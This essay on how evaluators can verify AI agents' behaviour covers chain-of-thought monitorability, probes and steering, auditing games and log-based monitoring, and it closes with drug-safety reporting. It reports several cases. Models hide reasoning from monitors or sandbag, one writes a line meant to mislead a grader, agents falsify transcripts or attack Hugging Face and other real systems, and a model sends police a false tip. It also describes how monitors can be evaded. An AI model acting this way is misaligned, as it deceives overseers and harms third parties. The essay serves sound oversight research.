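A chain of thought can be useful without being a complete account of the model's thinking. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) sets the narrower condition that if a harmful action requires reasoning, the incriminating part of that reasoning must appear in the text in a form the monitor can read. The condition doesn't cover harmful actions that require no reasoning. For example, the coding agent can delete a failing test with one command and may write nothing about it beforehand. Getting a customer's code past several safeguards would take planning, which is much harder to do without writing.

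How much a model can plan without writing depends partly on its design. A looped model runs each token through the same layers several times, so it can compute more before writing each word. Wang and colleagues doubled the number of loops in a small model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, from four to eight and told it to conceal its use of the user's guess. Its monitorability score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic problems and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions. In one puzzle, a larger model from the same family mentioned the guess in its reasoning 22 times with four loops, six times with six, and never with eight.

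But the scores hardly changed on five of the eight tasks, and a looped model from another company was no less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth. The DiffusionGemma study found that a model that drafts whole blocks of text at once was about as monitorable as its ordinary counterpart, although the researchers suspected that some of its reasoning was hidden. An unusual design is a reason to test the reasoning text again, but it doesn't by itself make the text worthless.

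The clearest warning among the leading models came in September 2026, when OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability compared with earlier models, according to the system card as quoted by Gizmodo. OpenAI also found in one test that just telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. In March, OpenAI had found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought even when told about a monitor. According to Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.1% on a measure of that control, and Astra scored 60.9%.

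OpenAI concluded that models of Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. It based this largely on tests in which it told the model to evade them. It found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, so it thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning. But the range of such tasks may be growing. Wang and colleagues cite work by Nanda showing that Astra can solve complex reasoning problems with no chain of thought.

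### Why the text is not enough without company information

METR found in its spring review of four companies that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. It based this partly on how well the models did on four benchmarks without written reasoning. But METR also had information about the models' architecture, from which it concluded that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. An evaluator who had only the text could not have known that. Outsiders had to guess about Astra's architecture, and in October Wang and colleagues still described its looped design as speculation.

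The evaluator also needs to know what the company rewarded in training. If it penalised the model whenever the reasoning mentioned cheating, the model may have learned to cheat without mentioning it. The companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out accidental effects. Wang and colleagues cite one paper on how length penalties make reasoning harder to monitor, and another on how training that grades only the outputs can also obscure the reasoning. A company could truthfully say that it never graded the chain of thought and still have made it less informative.

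Training may also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tests three methods of doing this. If a company uses such methods, evaluators need to know which tests it trained on, because a high score on those tests would be weak evidence of how the agent reasons elsewhere.

A company that answers every question may still not know why its model's reasoning has changed. Nishimura-Gasparian notes that control over the chain of thought rose from 2.6% in GPT-5 to 6.0% in GPT-5.1 and 15.4% in GPT-5.2, and that OpenAI seemed at least slightly unsure why. Evaluators therefore have to repeat the monitorability tests on each new model, even if they understood the last one well.

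## What do a model's weights and activations reveal?

White-box access lets an evaluator look for things the model never writes down. Each layer of the network produces a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. If the coding agent recognises a test but writes nothing about it, its activations may still differ from those in ordinary work. An evaluator with full access can record the activations, change them during a task, or retrain the model and see what it can do afterwards, but the hard part is working out what the activations mean.

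### How the main methods work

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, built one for deception. They told a model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, followed this with a true or false statement, and recorded the activations. They then fitted a formula that multiplies each activation by a coefficient and adds up the results, choosing coefficients that separate the honest cases from the dishonest ones. An evaluator can apply the same formula while the agent works and watch for high scores. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that simple probes could detect when models with a hidden backdoor were about to behave dangerously. But a probe detects whatever distinguishes its training examples, so one trained on pretended dishonesty may detect play-acting rather than deception.

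Steering changes the activations instead of just reading them. The evaluator runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they mention a test, and subtracts one set of activations from the other. The difference, v, is a direction that roughly stands for "this is a test". During a later task, the evaluator adds αv to the activations, using a positive α to strengthen the idea or a negative α to weaken it. If α is too far from zero, the model's output stops making sense.

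Other tools translate activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model together. The first copy receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The second rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate rebuilds. After training, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

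In one case, Anthropic told its model Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without using macros. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script that read "No_macro_used=True". The model gave no reason for the line in its written output, but the descriptions of its activations presented the line as a trick to mislead a grader.

These descriptions also contain false claims. For example, a description of a passage about a dynasty may name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often right than details, and that claims recurring across neighbouring tokens were more often right than those appearing once. They could check this only for claims about the model's input text, since nobody can look up a model's intentions, such as whether it meant to mislead a grader.

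An indirect way to check a description of a model's activations is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number under a system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of its activations, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction. The description had therefore captured something the model was using, at least in this toy case.

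Fine-tuning can bring out hidden abilities. The evaluator trains a copy of the model on one correct solution and tests it again on other problems of the same kind. One example can teach only a little, so a large increase in its score suggests that the model already had the skill.

### The search for a hidden objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then tested whether auditors could find it. The goal was to get high scores from the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training, even at the user's expense. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of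 these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams combined several methods, including searches of the training data, prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, and sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that each tend to respond to one topic.

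The successful teams had both white-box access and the training data, which is company information, while the fourth team had neither. Their success is therefore not clear evidence for white-box access alone. Later work suggests that the data mattered a great deal. Bricken and colleagues gave the same task to AI agents acting as auditors. The agents succeeded when their sparse autoencoder had been trained on the documents about the fictional study, and failed when it had been trained on text without them. The autoencoder may have worked mostly as a complicated way to search the data.

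Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this advantage by giving their auditing agents text descriptions of activations but no training data. Some agents still found the root cause. This is the best evidence so far that a model's internals can reveal a hidden objective by themselves. But the researchers read the activations at a layer where earlier work had located the relevant feature. When they used a later layer, the descriptions named individual biases but not the idea that connected them. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. When the agents could search only the documents from the first stage of training, they did well without the descriptions, and adding them didn't help.

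### Where black-box tools did better

Testing one model with one hidden objective is a narrow test. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One model flattered every user, for example, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per investigation. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

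With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none used activations. In each, a second model wrote many varied prompts, and the agent made the target continue raw text, write the user's next message, or begin its answer with words the agent had chosen. These black-box methods require more control over the input than an ordinary chat window gives, so an evaluator with only the public product might not be able to use them.

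White-box tools helped on the models that were easiest to audit, where they raised the auditing agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points compared with chat alone. Steering towards honesty did worst, with a success rate of 22.3% overall. It often made models falsely confess to misbehaviour, so the agent wasted time on false leads.

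Results varied widely around these averages. In one set of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, chat alone found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and a tool that answers questions about activations raised it to 14, but two of the black-box tools reached 15. For the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers, no white-box tool helped.

Sheshadri and colleagues caution that they implanted the behaviours with narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than behaviours that emerge on their own. The investigator was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it often failed to use evidence its tools had found. A more capable investigator might learn more from the same activations. Because every model had an implanted behaviour, the benchmark can't measure how often each tool would wrongly flag a model without one.

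### The cost in false alarms

Taylor and colleagues, working mainly at UK AISI, designed games to study sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger, and the other three did not sandbag. A blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use deception probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three innocent models and declared only Cedar fit for deployment, although Cedar was sandbagging. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine.

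The probes had correctly given Cedar high scores across many tests, but the blue team, with reason, didn't trust them enough to act on them. The red team had taught one innocent model and one sandbagging model to overuse double negatives, which triggered the probes. Another innocent model scored high only because the blue team had compared it with too small a set of ordinary conversations.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. Training on one worked example raised Cedar's scores so sharply that the team became 96% confident it was sandbagging. The team also cleared one of the innocent models. But it became less suspicious of Oak, the other sandbagger, because it ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking tasks where Oak was hiding its ability. In the end, the team classified two of the five models correctly.

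After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that training on one example would have raised Oak's score on those tasks by about 35 percentage points. The trigger raised it by only 13, so the training would have revealed the sandbagging but overstated its extent. The same training also raised a non-sandbagging model's score on science questions by 10 points. An evaluator who treats any such gain as proof of sandbagging will wrongly flag some models that only benefited from an example.

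White-box methods did better here than in *AuditBench* because the models' outputs revealed so little. An evaluator can expose a model's bias by finding the right question, and generating many varied questions is an effective way to search for it. But Cedar's wrong answers looked like a weaker model's, whatever the team asked. Access to internals and retraining is therefore most valuable for checking a claim that an agent *cannot* do something, where the evaluator has to rule out that the agent is hiding the ability.

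Both experiments are small. Taylor and colleagues used one blue team and ten models across a practice game and the final, which is too few to estimate an error rate. They also barred the red team from training models to defeat white-box detectors, though they cite earlier work showing that this is possible. A dishonest developer who knew which probes an evaluator would use could train a model to defeat them.

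False alarms matter even more when a probe monitors an agent in use. Suppose the coding agent steals code in one session in 10,000, and a probe flags 90% of those sessions and 1% of the harmless ones. In a million sessions, the probe will catch 90 of the 100 thefts but also flag about 10,000 harmless sessions. Fewer than one alert in a hundred will point to a theft. The alerts may be good enough for deciding which logs to read first, but not for accusing a company.

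### Steering a model away from the idea of a test

Activations can also help evaluators detect when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as aware if any of the 50 activation descriptions referred to a test. On 50 transcripts of real coding work, this method flagged two (4%), both of which were conversations about designing tests. They treated 4% as the noise level. The share of flagged responses exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing.

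The measure can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. On a test that tempted the model to blackmail an engineer, the measure detected less awareness than the model expressed in writing, apparently because 50 tokens were too few to cover a response of several thousand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the numbers to compare tests, not as the probability that a model knows it is being tested.

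To reduce a model's awareness that it was being tested, Anthropic's researchers measured the difference between its activations on two matched prompts, only one of which said the model was being tested. They subtracted this difference at every layer while the model worked, scaled to about a tenth of the activations' typical size, which usually kept its answers coherent. Signs of awareness fell on all six evaluations they sampled for this comparison. When Anthropic did this to Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in its own safety tests, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common.

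In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), Apollo Research and AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, argue that outside evaluators need to be able to run such tests themselves. They cite Apollo's experiments with OpenAI's o3, whose rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed remarks about testing from its reasoning. Removing remarks can't help when a model recognises a test without writing that down. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview showed unwritten awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases and written awareness in 0.8%.

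Apollo wants evaluators to get intermediate activations by default wherever they can reasonably suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness, in addition to raw chain of thought, fine-tuning access and versions of the model with weaker safeguards. If a company steers its models during its own tests, Apollo wants it to give outside evaluators an equivalent tool. This could be an interface with a setting for steering strength, so evaluators wouldn't need a copy of the weights.

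The argument for equal access is strong. If a company's staff found more misbehaviour after steering a model, an outsider who tested only the unsteered version has weaker evidence than the company. But Apollo goes too far in asking evaluators to assume that awareness always affects black-box results materially, since some measured effects have been modest. Apollo also has an interest in the outcome because it does this kind of testing for the leading companies.

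Steering also makes results harder to interpret. A steered model may misbehave because it no longer recognizes that it is being tested, or because the steering has disrupted something else. In *AuditBench*, for example, steering towards honesty produced false confessions. An evaluator needs to repeat the test with random steering directions of the same strength and check that the model still does ordinary tasks properly. If the company supplies the direction, the evaluator also needs to know how it was made, because the company could offer a weak one that leaves the model's awareness of the test largely intact.

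### How much weight the evidence can bear

Anthropic's researchers developed several of these tools, and its interpretability team still sees an urgent need to improve and evaluate them, as Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). The team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar shift during 2025, as Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

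Neither team has given up on looking inside models. Lindsey says the need for it is growing, both to catch misbehaviour as it happens and to investigate it afterwards. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. This need doesn't make the tools more accurate, and UK AISI's primer on monitorability, published the day before, also describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

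For now, white-box evidence is much better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. Nanda, quoted in Henry's *Whatever the Odds* (2026), is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". If a probe for deception finds none, there may be none, or the model may represent this kind of deception differently from the examples used to train the probe.

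The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, is working on a method that could support stronger claims. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the aim as using the structure a model learned in training to calculate how often it would fail catastrophically, without observing any failures. If the method worked, an evaluator could check a claim about a very low failure rate without running millions of tests. The method would still require an accurate description of the tasks the agent handles in deployment, and the research has not yet produced a working tool for large models.

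### Past actions and deployed copies

Even a perfect reading of the weights would show only what the model is disposed to do. It would not show whether the coding agent sent a customer's code to an outside address last Tuesday, because that depends on what the customer asked, which files the agent opened and which permissions it had. The weights contain none of this information, and they normally don't change while the agent works.

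After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI told them was no longer available to its own researchers either. They could still reconstruct much of what happened, but they couldn't run the transcripts through the same model and examine its activations at the moment it decided to act. That would have required both the transcripts and the exact checkpoint, so a company that deletes the checkpoint after an incident prevents this analysis even if it keeps every log.

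Inspecting a set of weights does not prove that the company uses them. With a copy, an evaluator can calculate the probability of each possible answer and compare the results with what the public service returns, which is a stronger check than comparing two sets of sampled answers. But this covers only the service the evaluator can reach. The company could run a different checkpoint for its own staff, or switch to a new one the day after the inspection. A digital fingerprint of the file would show that two copies are identical, but not which copy the servers load when an employee starts the agent. The evaluator needs trustworthy records from the servers to establish that.

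## What do records of the agent's real use reveal?

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). If Anthropic had stated in August that its models had never sent anything to the police, a search of the company's records for 18 July could have refuted the claim in minutes, but testing the model or inspecting its weights could not have.

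### What a usable record contains

Suppose a developer claims that its coding agent has never sent a customer's code to an outside address without permission, and an evaluator finds a session that looks suspicious. The evaluator needs several kinds of records to judge both the session and the claim.

| Record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Prompts, including the system prompt | Whether the customer asked for the transfer |
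| Tool calls and their results | What the agent tried to do and what came back |
| Actions, as other systems logged them | Whether the code really left |
| Permissions at the time | Whether the agent had the right to send it |
| Model version and settings | Whether this was the agent that evaluators had tested |
| Monitor alerts, with times and reviewers' decisions | Whether anyone noticed, and how soon |
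| Total number of runs | How common such transfers are |

Some of this evidence disappears quickly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that systems rarely store the full text a model received at a given step, and that the documents an agent retrieved may have changed before an investigator looks for them. An investigator asking why the agent sent the file may therefore find a web page that no longer contains the instruction the agent followed.

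When a customer runs the agent, the records are often split between the customer and the developer. The developer may hold the prompts and answers that passed through its API, while the customer holds the network logs and the list of permissions. With only the developer's half, an evaluator might see the command to send a file but not whether the file arrived. Dehghantanha and Homayoun think that companies using someone else's model are usually the first to detect an incident, and point out that model providers have no standard way to disclose their evidence to outsiders. Both halves contain users' private data, which limits who may read them.

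The agent's own transcript is weaker evidence than a log on a separate server that the agent can't write to. METR's report on the break-in at Hugging Face, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, always on a small scale. Rein's *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026) argues that investigators should treat agents' transcripts as untrusted input, and that companies should protect the systems that record and display them as security-critical infrastructure.

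For now, records of an agent's real use can still reveal misbehaviour. Rein thinks current AI systems are relatively bad at concealing it, and that the incidents of 2026 left a lot of evidence in logs and reasoning. The records may become less informative, however. In December, UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

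### How many runs an evaluator has to read

Suppose the coding agent does something harmful in one run in 100,000, and an evaluator draws runs at random from the complete logs. The chance that a sample of 100,000 contains no harmful run is

(1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.37

so the evaluator has a 63% chance of finding at least one. With 300,000 runs the chance rises to 95%. The formula is the same as for clean test runs, but the evaluator no longer has to assume that the tasks resemble real ones, because they are real ones.

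An evaluator who knows the total number of runs can use such a finding to estimate how many were harmful. If the agent ran 10 million times last month, a sample of 300,000 is 3% of the total. An evaluator who found three harmful runs in that sample would estimate about 100 for the month, though with so few cases the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 290. Without the total, the evaluator would know only that harm had occurred at least three times. Databases of drug side effects have a similar gap, since they collect reports of harm but don't count the people who took the drug.

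Even a large sample can miss a single case, so an evaluator checking a claim that an agent never does something has to search every run. This is easy if the harmful act leaves a specific mark in the logs. For example, if the network logs list every address the agent connected to, a short program can compare all 10 million runs with the list of permitted addresses. But no such program can determine whether the agent deleted a failing test because the test was wrong or to avoid fixing the bug. Someone has to read and judge those runs, and with 10 million runs, an AI monitor has to do most of the reading.

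### What a monitor's alerts are worth

At the same harm rate, the 10 million runs include 100 harmful ones. A monitor that catches 80% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones will find 80 of the 100, along with about 10,000 false alarms. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alert, checking them all takes 1,680 hours, or 42 working weeks. This is expensive but possible, whereas nobody could read all 10 million runs.

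The other 20 harmful runs are among almost 10 million that the monitor didn't flag. The evaluator would need to read about 1.4 million randomly chosen unflagged runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Testing the monitor on staged or known harmful runs is usually easier. Customer complaints are a useful source of known cases because they don't depend on the monitor.

An evaluator who receives only the alerts can check whether the company handled them properly, but can't estimate how many cases the monitor missed. Access to the unflagged runs lets the evaluator look for missed harm, but without the alerts, they can't tell whether the company already knew about it.

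### METR's specification

METR's access specification of October 2026 asks for internal transcripts, including those from training, the ability to sample from checkpoints, and enough capacity to process about 400 million input tokens a minute. In a day, that comes to

400 million × 60 × 24 = 576 billion tokens

which is enough to read all 10 million runs in the example once, if they average 57,600 tokens each. Long coding sessions can be much longer, so the evaluator might need several days or have to choose which runs to read in full.

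Transcripts from training could show whether an agent's misbehaviour had appeared before deployment. By sampling from checkpoints, an evaluator can put the same model back in the same situation and measure how often it repeats the behaviour. This was not possible at OpenAI because the main model in the Hugging Face incident was no longer available. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants to interview staff and run classifiers over training data after an incident, to see how often similar behaviour occurred during training.

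Evaluators need time to interpret transcripts as well as the capacity to read them. Even if the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR received from OpenAI had averaged a million tokens each, the capacity in the specification would have covered them in under four minutes. METR still needed six days on site to work out what they meant. It delegated much of that analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, and used about $400,000 in free API credits during the investigation. An evaluator who relies on AI readers has to test them on cases with known answers, just as a company has to test its monitors.

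### Apollo's claims about monitoring

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, set out Apollo Research's view of what a developer should be able to claim about its monitors. They write that AI monitors, often built from the developer's own internal models, are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies. They propose six claims, beginning with coverage, capability and trust.

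The coverage claim is that monitors are in place wherever the company uses agents internally. To check it, an evaluator needs a list of agent runs that doesn't come from the monitoring system, such as the records of the servers that run the models. The evaluator can then look for runs that never reached a monitor. If the company hands over only monitored transcripts, coverage will look perfect even if some runs weren't monitored.

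The capability claim is that the monitors would detect a rogue deployment inside the company if one occurred. The evaluator needs the monitors' results on staged cases and past incidents, and the times of each alert, review and response. Rein links to an OpenAI incident report that gives all three times. The company's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes, a person began to review the case three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. Although the alert came quickly, the agent could have done a lot of damage before anyone stopped it.

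Results on staged cases should be read with caution. In *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), UK AISI found that one monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them. The 80% in the earlier example would therefore mean little unless the evaluator knew which cases it came from. Real incidents make better test cases but are rare, so every incident file is worth keeping.

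The trust claim is that the monitors can be trusted. If the monitor and the coding agent are versions of the same model, they may share the same blind spots, and a monitor with goals of its own might not report what it detects. The evaluator needs to know which model the monitor is and how the company trained it, and needs a record of its decisions on harmless and harmful runs. The evaluator can check those decisions by giving the same transcripts to another company's model and to human reviewers, then examining the cases where they disagree.

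monika_j and Hobbhahn also ask whether the company would disclose an incident appropriately. To judge this, an evaluator can use the dates in the incident files to compare when the company first knew about a problem with when it told the people affected.

In October, Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposed the more demanding claim that subversion "was never attempted during internal deployment". Subversion here means a model trying to undermine the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors. Failed attempts are harder to find than successful ones because they may do no noticeable damage.

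A company probably can't prove with monitors of this kind that subversion never occurs. It could reasonably claim, for example, that it searched 98% of last year's internal runs with a monitor that catches 80% of realistic staged attempts, and that it found no real ones. An evaluator with the records could check each part of that claim. Apollo will have a chance to try something similar at OpenAI. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months there examining, among other things, whether subversion occurs during internal deployment.

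### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test of hacking skills. According to METR, OpenAI began the experiments on 8 July, launching tens of thousands of agents that it meant to work alone. Many were unintentionally given impossible tasks and started looking for ways to cheat. That evening some of them began to exchange messages, and about 1,200 eventually joined in. By the afternoon of 11 July roughly 700 agents were attacking Hugging Face, apparently to learn more about the program that scored their work.

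Hugging Face's forensic team reconstructed about 17,600 attack actions from the logs, which could show what the attackers did but not why. OpenAI's transcripts revealed the motive. They included the agents' raw chains of thought and showed that the agents had recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks.

Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident because it arose much earlier in development. This is right, but testing single agents earlier would still have missed an important part of it. Such tests might have shown that an agent would cheat, but not that hundreds would organise themselves. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

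An evaluator who could read the transcripts as the agents produced them would have had the earliest warning. More than two days passed between the first messages and the attack. METR puts the number of agents launched in the "tens of thousands." Even if OpenAI launched 100,000, the 1,200 participants were 1.2% of the total, and a random sample of 300 transcripts would have had a 97% chance of including at least one of theirs. In the first few hours, when just over 50 agents had joined, the chance would have been about 14%. These odds assume that the evaluator sampled only from this test. A sample of 300 from everything OpenAI's agents did that week could easily have missed the participants.

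Outsiders arrived on the evening of 29 July, 18 days after the attack on Hugging Face began. Their first visit lasted two days. They returned in August to clarify how OpenAI had put the data together, and again for a more complete set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps. A small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing. They didn't learn until the third visit that a word they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was an agent's name.

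These corrections are evidence that the investigators could challenge what they received, and that a single delivery of logs would have been a poor basis for a report. But OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents that occurred during training. The investigation therefore can't show whether similar behaviour had happened before.

### Incidents already in Anthropic's records

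OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident prompted Anthropic to search its existing records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs. Anthropic found that three of its models had compromised real systems belonging to three organisations, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that helped run the tests, had left the test environment connected to the internet.

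Anthropic also ran a much larger search, covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, had attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. A random sample of 300,000 of the 481 million transcripts would have had about a 0.25% chance of including any of those four runs. But all the incidents came from evaluations built by the same partner. A reviewer who read a few runs from each evaluation and checked whether each environment was really offline would have been much more likely to find the problem.

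The transcripts alone could also have misled a reviewer. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, so an attack on a real website would have looked like part of the exercise. The reviewer would have needed the network settings or logs to see that the target was real.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another search by Anthropic, for models that had broken out of their sandboxes or used mistakes in how staff had set up the sandboxes. The search found some of these mistakes but no model that had broken through the sandbox to outside systems. The finding that no model broke through covers only evaluations run inside Anthropic's own sandbox tooling, so an outsider would need to know how many ran elsewhere to judge how much it proves.

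A search for sandbox escapes wouldn't be designed to catch the false tip to the police, which involved no escape. Haiku 4.5 had internet access and was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, as Anthropic had instructed. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The model wrote that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the website gave no description.

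The tip was in the police website's records from the first day, but it was marked as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police. They learned about it when Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days later. They could then find the tip in their own records, but they had no way to know that an AI model had sent it until Anthropic told them.

A log of tool calls would have shown the tip soonest. Someone checking a daily list of the forms that Anthropic's models submitted to outside websites could have found it by 19 July. An evaluator with access to company information might have prevented it by reading the instructions beforehand and asking why they didn't mention forms. Querying Haiku 4.5 could have revealed that it would invent a witness statement, but only if the evaluator had thought to test for this.

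Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". An outsider could test the monitoring on the 18 July transcript, which contains the false tip, along with staged cases that Anthropic hasn't seen and many harmless form submissions from real runs. The harmless submissions are needed to show whether the monitors catch the false tip only because they flag every form.

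## How do drug regulators see harm after a drug is approved?

Drug regulators have spent decades looking for rare harm in real use, known as pharmacovigilance, mostly with evidence that companies, doctors and insurers hold. They do this because trials before approval are too small to find every danger. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 by the rule of three. At that rate, two million patients would have 2,000 cases. Trials also often exclude pregnant women and people with several illnesses, who may take the drug once it is on sale.

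### What the maker has to report

The US federal regulation *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* (eCFR) requires a drug's maker to report any serious and unexpected adverse event to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 calendar days of learning of it. Serious events include deaths, hospital admissions, lasting disability and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't list it, or lists only something milder or less specific. For example, hepatic necrosis (death of liver tissue) is unexpected if the label mentions only hepatitis, because necrosis is more severe.

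The duty covers events "whether or not considered drug related", and a maker may report an event and still deny that the drug caused it. A maker therefore can't usually withhold a report by arguing that the patient was already ill. For studies run after approval, however, the maker has to send a 15-day report only if it concludes there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event, and its periodic reports leave out the study's other events. The results may still reach the FDA by other routes, but this rule gives the maker more discretion over some of the best evidence.

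For events that don't meet the 15-day test, the maker sends reports every quarter for three years after approval and every year after that. Each case report gives the patient's age, the dose, the dates of treatment and any other medicines the patient was taking. It also records whether the problem went away when the patient stopped the drug and whether it came back when the patient took it again. If both happened, that is about the strongest evidence a single case can offer that the drug caused the problem. The maker must keep its records, including raw data and correspondence, for ten years. If it fails to keep records or to report, the FDA may withdraw the drug's approval.

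The EU has the same 15-day limit for serious cases and allows 90 days for the rest. Directive 2001/83/EC also requires each maker to have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance, who lives and works in the EU, and to keep a master file that describes its safety system. A national regulator can ask for a copy at any time, and the maker must supply it within seven days. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) mentions that the agency's product database records where each master file is, which helps inspectors find it.

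Inspections matter because a regulator can't tell from the reports alone how many the company failed to send. An FDA guide archived in 2004 told inspectors to check that a company had procedures for recognising serious and unexpected events, and to take copies if they found serious deficiencies.

### Finding a signal in the reports

The FDA kept its drug reports in the FAERS database until 11 March 2026, when it moved them to a new system, AEMS. It now publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. The FDA says its older databases together took in about 6 million reports a year, but that total includes reports on vaccines, cosmetics, animal products and medical devices, which have their own reporting rules. The EU's database, EudraVigilance, held 31.2 million reports on 17.9 million cases at the end of 2025. Some cases have more than one report because drug makers and regulators send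 updates.

Nobody can read all of these reports with equal care, so regulators use statistics to decide where to look. One of the simplest measures is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which Evans, Waller and Davis described in a 2001 paper in *Pharmacoepidemiology and Drug Safety*. It compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular event with the share for all other drugs. Suppose the event is liver injury:

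| | Reports of liver injury | All reports |
|---|---|---|
| The drug | 30 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 300 | 100,000 |

PRR = (30 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (300 ÷ 100,000) = 3% ÷ 0.3% = 10

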